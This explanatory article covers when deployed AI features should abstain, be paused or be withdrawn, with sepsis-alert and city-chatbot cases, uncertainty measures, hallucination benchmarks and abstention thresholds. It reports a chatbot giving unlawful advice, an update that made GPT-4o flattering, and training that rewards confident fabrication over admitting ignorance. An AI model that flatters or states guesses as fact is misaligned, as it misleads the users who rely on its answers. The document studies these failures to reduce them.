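# When a deployed AI feature should abstain, be paused or be withdrawn

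## What it means for an AI feature to abstain, pause or be withdrawn

An AI feature is a function of a product or service whose output comes from a trained model, such as a sepsis alert in a hospital's record system or a chatbot on a city's website. It can be unreliable on a single case that is unlike anything in the model's training data, or on all cases because the model or its surroundings have changed. If only one case is affected, the model can abstain, meaning it gives no answer or marks the case as indeterminate, and then continue with the next. If all cases are affected, someone has to revert the feature to an earlier version, pause it or withdraw it.

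COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, abstains routinely. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and other records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 4 to 48 hours before clinicians would suspect it. Before scoring a patient, it compares the data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients, and labels the case indeterminate if the match is too poor. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, report that this happened in roughly 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Each abstention affects one patient at one time, whereas a pause stops the alerts for every patient, as when the University of Michigan paused a different sepsis model in April 2020.

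New York City released its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts how journalists' tests found answers that would have led businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. A chatbot that declines some questions but still answers others is abstaining. In February 2026 the city withdrew the chatbot entirely.

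### Declining a case

Research on language models uses "abstention" broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the refusal to provide an answer and groups the reasons for it under the query, the model and human values. A question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or the answer may be harmful. Refusals to give harmful answers follow from a content policy and would be right even for a model that never made a mistake, so we can learn little about a model's reliability from them.

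A deferral is an abstention that passes the case to a named person or another system. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label does not do this, and Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat a patient with this label differently from one with a low score. The fallback is whatever takes over when the model abstains or the feature is off. For COMPOSER, that is the usual monitoring for sepsis by nurses and doctors.

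Coverage is the share of cases an abstaining model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Either number alone gives a misleading description of the model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cautious model that attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all the questions, the cautious model gets far fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%), but the bolder one gets far more right (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. A fair test of that would compare them at the same coverage, because the bolder model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

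OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Coverage, the share of questions answered, therefore fell from 99% to 48%, and selective risk, the share of those answers that were wrong, fell from about 76% to about 54%. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers and nearly two thirds fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

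Choosing well when to abstain requires some estimate of confidence. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains that when a well-calibrated medical model predicts 0.8, the event happens 80% of the time. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients in the right order. For example, a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may understate the risk for all patients in a hospital where 20% do.

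### From one case to the whole feature

A broader step than abstaining on a single case is to restrict the feature to some users or topics. In January 2026 Google removed its AI summaries from certain searches about liver tests, after an investigation found that they gave reference ranges that did not account for age, sex or ethnicity. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google kept the summaries for health searches in general. Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reports that Meta cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters the same month while it developed a version for them.

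Operators can also alert staff and keep the model running. An alert puts the whole feature under review and takes up people's time, so it is not necessarily milder than a restriction, even though users notice nothing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) reserves alerts for cases where there is evidence that something has changed but too few confirmed outcomes to retrain the model safely. By default, it assumes that an alert costs a twentieth as much as retraining and a rollback costs a fifth as much.

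A rollback returns the feature to an earlier version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had made its replies too flattering. A rollback fixes faults introduced by an update, but not problems caused by changes in the outside world, which can affect the old version just as much. To catch bad versions early, software teams commonly use a canary release, which sends a small share of real traffic to the new version before everyone gets it.

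A pause switches the feature off for a time, with the intention of restoring it. A withdrawal removes it with no set date for its return. The two look identical to the user on the day they happen. A withdrawal can come within days of launch. An AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day, and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*).

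Any of these steps can depend on someone's judgement at the time or follow from a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that starts a pause, rollback or review. Either way, someone has to be able to act. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, say that health systems using AI alerts are responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly. This ability matters most for a hospital that buys a proprietary model, because the hospital may have no way to repair it.

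### Why a working feature stops working

A new model version can introduce new faults. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, the same questions from a radiology training exam twice, several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Ordinary randomness in a language model's output and updates aimed at other abilities may each explain part of the difference. Mammography models that regulators have already cleared also receive regular software updates, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

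Sometimes a model's inputs change while the model stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, describes a breast-screening model that began to recall three times as many women for further tests because a software update to the mammography equipment had subtly altered the images. The inputs to Google's mammography system also shifted when 12 British screening sites ran it on live cases, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The sites did not let the system affect care, so the need to reset its threshold, the score above which it flags a mammogram, became clear before any woman's treatment depended on it.

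The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which changed the population's risk of death from infection. A model trained on unvaccinated patients would keep predicting the old risk for vaccinated patients with the same recorded symptoms. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct output, the scanner update changed P(X), the distribution of inputs, while vaccination changed P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

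Finally, people may put the feature to a new use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less often a year earlier. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour. New uses change both the inputs and what counts as a good answer, so a model may pass every existing test without having been tested on what people now want from it.

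Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Sadeghian and colleagues use the word alone only for a changed relation, while Rotalinti and colleagues also apply it to changed inputs, even when the cause is a faulty measurement, such as an eye test on a light box whose bulbs have dimmed. Sadeghian and colleagues class such faults separately as data corruption, which looks like drift but requires repairing the data, and they call adapting to corruption "an error rather than a repair". Suppose a hospital's temperature feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit by mistake. The model's errors would rise, just as they would if the patients had changed. Retraining on the faulty feed would teach the model that 98 degrees is normal, and it would fail again once an engineer fixed the feed.

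The speed of a decline in performance is a poor guide to whether drift or anomalous inputs caused it. Guan and colleagues associate drift with a usually gradual decline and anomalous inputs with sudden failures, but the scanner update was a case of drift, and an update can arrive overnight. It is more useful to check whether the new data are valid. The altered mammograms were real images from equipment that would stay in service, so the remedy was to adjust the model's threshold.

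Label delay, the time between a model's output and learning whether it was right, makes the diagnosis harder. It can last years for a cancer that a screening model missed, and the British evaluation of Google's system used 39 months of follow-up. Checks on the inputs alone avoid this wait because they can flag a suspect value, such as a temperature of 98 in a Celsius field, as soon as it arrives.

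### Counting right and wrong alerts

Three measures recur in the medical evidence. The counts below are invented but closely follow COMPOSER's published performance in intensive care. They show 10,000 assessments, 500 of them for patients who go on to develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 665 | 1,065 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,835 | 8,935 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

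Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly does not flag (8,835 of 9,500, or 93%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (400 of 1,065, or about 38%). A nurse experiences positive predictive value most directly. Here, five in eight alerts are false, even though sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

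Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With 200 septic cases instead of 500, and the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would produce 160 true alerts and 686 false ones, lowering the value to 19%. COMPOSER shows the same pattern. Shashikumar and colleagues fixed its sensitivity at 80%, and its specificity was about 93% in both settings, but 38% of its alerts were right in intensive care and 20.1% in the emergency department. A model's alerts can therefore become less trustworthy when a disease becomes rarer, even if nothing is wrong with the model, and more trustworthy during an outbreak.

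The first version of the widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in earlier research on admitted patients cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The second version ranks patients by risk fairly well, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, but its positive predictive value is still low and it still produces many alerts.

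### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A rule for switching off a feature can err by leaving a harmful feature on or by removing a useful one, and making the rule stricter against one error makes the other more likely. The MyCity bot is an example of a harmful feature left on. The Markup and its partner newsroom tested it in 2024, and it stayed online until February 2026, when a new mayor looking for budget savings shut it down.

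The harm from removing a useful feature is harder to see, because nobody records the alerts it would have sent. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments, before and after nurses began to receive COMPOSER's alerts. Deployment was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis, a figure that *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* repeats. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other improvements in care between 2021 and 2023. But if even part of the fall is due to the model, removing it needlessly for a month would lead to more deaths.

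Abstention involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. A stricter rule prevents more false alerts but also makes the model abstain for more patients it would have classified correctly. This loss was small in COMPOSER's tests. In the median patient group, the model abstained throughout the period before onset for 1.1% of the patients with sepsis.

How much weight each type of error deserves depends on the feature's job. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a screening system may tolerate more false positives, while a diagnostic or triage system needs tighter limits because even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients. The weight depends equally on what people will use instead. Closing MyCity sent business owners to NYC.gov, the city's own information site. A hospital that turns off a sepsis model goes back to relying on staff to spot sepsis without it, and in the San Diego departments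 the death rate was higher without the model.

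## How a model's uncertainty is measured

A model can abstain on the right cases only if some measurable signal indicates when its answer may be wrong. Several such signals exist, and developers can test each one by ranking cases by the signal, withholding the answers to the most doubtful ones and measuring how far the error rate falls among the rest. The signals differ in the resources they need and in which errors they miss.

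### Output probabilities

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a brain-scan model gives "bleed" a score of 2 and "no bleed" a score of 0, its output probability for a bleed is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Values near 50% mark doubtful cases. This measure requires no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities.

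The probability may be badly calibrated. Perhaps only 73% of the scans given an 88% probability of a bleed really show one. Developers can often correct this with a sample of labelled cases, for instance by dividing every raw score by the same constant. Here, dividing by 2 lowers the output to 73%. Recalibration helps a doctor who needs to know the actual risk, but it doesn't change which cases the model declines to answer at a given coverage. The scans stay in the same order of certainty, so a model that withholds its answers on the least certain tenth will withhold them for the same patients as before.

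Softmax also assigns no probability to an image belonging to none of the classes. If a knee scan is sent to the brain-bleed model by mistake, the model will still output a probability of a bleed, which could be 99%.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

To build a "deep ensemble", developers train several copies of one model design for the same task, each from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on cases that resemble the training data and to diverge elsewhere, so their disagreement is a measure of uncertainty. Five copies require five rounds of training and five computations per case. A hospital usually cannot do this with a commercial product. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that nearly all such techniques need the product's training data, its internal weights or its intermediate outputs.

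The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, needs only the final answer from the product it monitors. The team trained five submodels of different designs to detect bleeding inside the skull, as the commercial detector does. Each submodel analyzes the scan independently, and the monitor calculates the share of the five that agree with the detector, from 0% to 100%. A radiologist can proceed when all five agree, but has reason to look again or ask for a second opinion when agreement is low. The team tested the design on nearly 3,000 scans.

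When the detector reported a bleed, warnings improved accuracy at every level of prevalence (the share of patients who have a bleed). When it reported no bleed, warnings helped modestly where bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the benefit where bleeds were rare.

The share of a monitor's warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads scans from 1,000 patients, and a monitor flags every missed bleed along with 5% of the correct negatives. If 300 patients have a bleed, the detector misses 30, and the monitor raises about 63 warnings, 30 of them correct. If only 20 patients have one, the detector misses 2, and the monitor still raises about 49 warnings, only 2 of them correct. A radiologist who has already checked 40 false warnings may check the next one less carefully.

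Monitoring improved as the team added submodels, and Fang and colleagues recommend using four or five. More training data also helped, though the gains levelled off after about a quarter of the dataset. The monitor's mistakes came mostly from scans that are hard for radiologists too, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that look like blood. Ensembles in general have this weakness, because models trained on similar images can all misread the same one, and their agreement then looks like certainty. The monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. Each new use requires a new set of labelled cases.

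### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can check whether the input resembles anything in the training data instead of examining the model's answer. They store a set of training cases, usually as the lists of numbers that the model's inner layers produce for them. They then measure how far each new case lies from its nearest neighbours in the set and reject it if the distance exceeds a cutoff. COMPOSER checks new patients in a similar way, using a cutoff set by conformal prediction, a method that derives cutoffs from past cases.

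Such a test requires some storage and a search for each case. It can miss cases that look familiar but have an unexpected answer. The vaccinated COVID-19 patients in the earlier example would pass the test, even though the model would overstate their risk of death. The test can also reject unfamiliar cases that the model handles well, such as a scan from a new machine.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

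A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, if a model is asked for a birthday and gives "September" a probability of 30% and then "30" a probability of 10%, the answer "September 30" has a probability of 3%, which suggests a guess.

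The probability a model assigns to its answer takes almost no extra computation to obtain when the provider discloses token probabilities, which not all do. Its main defect as a measure of uncertainty is that it applies to a particular wording rather than to the meaning. A model may assign a high total probability to one date but divide it among "September 30", "30 September" and "Sept. 30th", so that each looks unlikely. Long answers also get low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens.

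A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Generating five answers takes roughly five times as much computation as generating one.

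*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested both stated confidence and repeated answers. GPT-4o reviewed 626 medicines taken by 92 older emergency patients and recommended which ones to stop. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were right. Some could have done serious harm, such as one to stop a blood thinner in a patient with a recent clot. The researchers sampled five answers for each decision and weighted the vote by the model's stated confidence in each. The resulting confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when it was wrong.

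That floor is partly a result of arithmetic. In a vote between two options, stopping a medicine or continuing it, the winner always has at least half the weight, so the figure could hardly have dropped below 50%. Better evidence of overconfidence is that most values lay near the top of the scale and that deferring the less confident cases to a reviewer helped only slightly. The researchers measured the effect of deferral with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. As they varied the share of deferred cases, F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 with repeated answers and from 0.58 to 0.69 with stated confidence alone.

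Free-text answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no decisions because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the sampled answers by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go into one group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Comparing the answers takes additional computation beyond generating them.

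In an invented case, a city chatbot answers two questions about a public swimming pool, ten times each. The pool moved its Sunday opening time from 9 to 10 last month, after the model's training data ended.

| | When does it open on Sunday? | When was it built? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 answers | "9 a.m." | "1962" |
| 3 answers | "At nine" | "1964" |
| 3 answers | "Nine in the morning" | "1971" |
| Entropy over wordings | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
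| Entropy over meanings | 0 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Correct answer | 10 a.m. | 1962 |

Entropy over wordings cannot distinguish the two questions. Semantic entropy can, and it correctly marks the building date as a guess. But it gives the best possible score to the opening time, which is wrong. Repeated sampling detects answers that vary at random, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

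Such mistakes are common in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025. They then added a check in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The shares of right answers below come from the study, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from its scores by subtraction.

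| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check requires only a second answer and a comparison, and it cut GPT-5's selective risk from about 47% to 25%. This is a large gain, but a quarter of the GPT-5 answers that passed were still wrong, as were more than a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

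### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer will be right from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a question. Developers train the probe on questions with known answers. Once trained, it adds very little computation and needs only one answer to each question. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, cites earlier evidence that activations carry information about factual accuracy.

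Probes require access to the model's internals, so most buyers of commercial models can't use them. Their accuracy also depends on the questions they were trained on. A probe trained on trivia learns to detect errors in trivia, and may do badly on questions about tenancy law.

### What training does to calibration

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which tends to produce good calibration. If the model gives a group of statements too much probability, lowering it would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes it down. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. The preprint reproduces charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental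 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how this can happen when the reward favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, which shifts the model towards detailed fabrication.

A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods, and the preprint shows that after pretraining it must. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or erroneous when half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task, by labelling as valid the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. The theorem is

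error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Spelling follows patterns, so labelling is easy and the bound is low. Birthdays follow none. For a birthday missing from the training data, labelling is close to a coin toss, and twice 50% is nearly 100%. The ratio |V|/|E| takes almost nothing off, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also small, the model will therefore make up most such birthdays.

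In a simplified setting with random facts, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies only to pretraining. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, notes that a program never hallucinates, meaning it never states a plausible falsehood, if it uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

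Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, though assistants still guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gave "I don't know" its own reward. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models, and changing the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and abstention.

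### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

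If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score at p = 60% | Expected score at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

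The ranking of the two OpenAI models compared in the previous section depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per hundred SimpleQA questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini's 75 wrong answers reduce its score to −51, while gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26 reduce its score to −4. The newer model scores higher at any penalty above about 0.04. At a penalty of 1, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both, because it would score 0.

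The preprint reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. OpenAI argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will change little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that the model can take it into account.

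### Objections to the argument

Models carry some usable information about their own errors, since the two-answer check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds while losing only a seventh of its right ones. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) therefore goes too far in objecting that better grading cannot work because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks grounding. The paper treats "I don't know" as just another phrase that the model produces when the context resembles places where it appeared in training.

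Telling a model the stakes is useful, but it does not replace a good signal of uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the question, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 1, stating the scoring raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, while the check alone raised it to 0.28. The check also helped Gemini 3 Pro more than stating the scoring did, while the two measures helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equally.

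The incentive to guess is also weaker in some tests than in others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that the argument that grading encourages guessing is strongest for multiple choice, where a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. With open questions, the reward for guessing depends on the model having some idea of the answer. Grading may therefore better explain why a model states a hunch as fact than why it invents a birthday, which gains almost nothing.

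The formula proves that guessing raises expected scores on these tests, and the experiment shows that a useful check lowers accuracy, but neither shows that a company rejected such a check for that reason. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence the choice of data, designs and algorithms throughout development, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedges such as "I would guess".

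### How often models decline

SimpleQA's questions all have an answer, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench largely from questions that cannot be answered as asked, because the answer is unknown, a necessary detail is missing or the premise is false. They tested 20 language models on 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training should help most. A carefully written instruction to the model improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

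OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found the opposite for the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The two results may be compatible, because longer reasoning could make a model more likely to decline when it cannot recall a fact, but also more likely to fill in a missing detail and solve the problem anyway. A test would need both factual questions and problems with missing details to measure both effects.

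More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The table shows the models with the most right answers since then, using Artificial Analysis' results from April 2026 (*AA-Omniscience*), September (a later edition of *AA-Omniscience*) and late 2026 (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The last two columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

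| Results from | Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Late 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds in well under a year. The improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Most of it came from models answering more questions correctly, since the share they declined hardly changed. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to about 57% of the questions it did not get right, and GPT-5.5 did so for about 86%.

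Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In September another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know, which may be most of the test. OpenAI similarly points out that a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows each answer.

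Developers may also revise the figures they publish. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that on launch day OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

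## Deciding when the model should not answer

Developers can use an uncertainty signal to rank cases from the safest to the most doubtful, but they still have to choose where in the ranking the model stops answering. The best cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, how much time and money it takes to have a person handle the case instead, and how often that person gets it wrong.

### Chow's rule

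Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a review costs R, and reviewers err on a share h of cases. If the model's chance of error on a case is p, letting it answer costs pC on average. Handing the case over costs R + hC, because a reviewer's mistake does as much harm as the model's. The model should therefore abstain when

pC > R + hC, which is the same as p > R/C + h.

This is a form of Chow's rule. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces the idea to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970, the first about machines that read printed characters. The usual version, given in *Odds Law* (2026), combines R and hC into a single cost of abstaining. The model answers only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error). On tests that penalise wrong answers, the same rule gives the break-even confidence of L/(1 + L), with costs measured in exam points.

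For example, suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 20, a review counts as a loss of 1, and reviewers err on 2% of cases. Handing over a case then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, so the model should abstain when its chance of error is above 1.4/20, or 7%. Now suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups.

| Cases | Model's chance of error | Expected model errors | Cost if the model answers | Cost if a person reviews |
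|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | 7 | 140 | 980 |
| 200 | 6% | 12 | 240 | 280 |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 500 | 140 |

Only the last group is cheaper to hand over. The next table compares the possible policies.

| Policy | Total cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 880 | 100% | 4.4% |
| Defer the 25% group | 520 | 90% | 2.1% |
| Defer the 6% and 25% groups | 560 | 70% | 1.0% |
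| Defer everything | 1,400 | 0% | no answers |

Deferring two groups halves the selective risk again but raises the total cost, because reviewing the 6% group costs more than the errors it prevents. A developer who forgot that reviewers also make mistakes would set the threshold at 1/20, or 5%, and so defer the 6% group.

The costs are often guesses, so it's worth trying several values. If a wrong answer cost 30 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 5.3%, and deferring both groups would be right. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) recommend that developers set explicit, adjustable thresholds according to the clinical consequences. They also want evaluations to count both the unsound recommendations a system issues and the sound ones it withholds.

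Calibration matters more here than it did for ranking. If a model estimates a 10% chance of error for the group whose true rate is 6%, a 7% threshold will send all 200 cases to reviewers unnecessarily.

Having ordinary software compare a calibrated confidence score with the threshold is safer than writing the threshold into a language model's instructions and letting the model apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the second approach with 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Told to answer only if their chance of being right was at least 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The larger models that Kalai and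 colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so size may help.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage a developer could choose. To draw it, the developer ranks labelled cases by confidence, highest first, and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In the example above, the selective risk is 1.0% at 70% coverage, 2.1% at 90% and 4.4% at 100%. If the confidence signal were useless, the curve would be flat at 4.4%, because abstaining would remove the same share of right and wrong answers.

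*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares methods by the area under this curve, where a smaller area is better. The area is convenient for ranking methods in general, but it includes coverage levels that nobody would use. A hospital that needs its model to answer at least 80% of cases should compare the curves between 80% and 100% coverage.

A single curve can also hide which kinds of error remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that, on images of the digestive tract, accuracy rose from 68% when the model answered every case to 85% when it kept only the quarter it was most confident about. Specificity rose to 98.5%, but sensitivity reached only 61%, so the model still missed about four in ten of the abnormal images it kept. If a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in screening, each kind of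 error needs its own curve and its own weight.

### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the method behind COMPOSER's cut-off for unfamiliar patients, the model outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the set will contain the right answer as often as the developer chooses, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose the developer of the brain-scan model has a calibration set of nine scans that were not used in training. The developer scores each scan as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that the correct answer got a low probability. From lowest to highest, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.27, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.62. With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a target of 0.9, the position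 is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.62.

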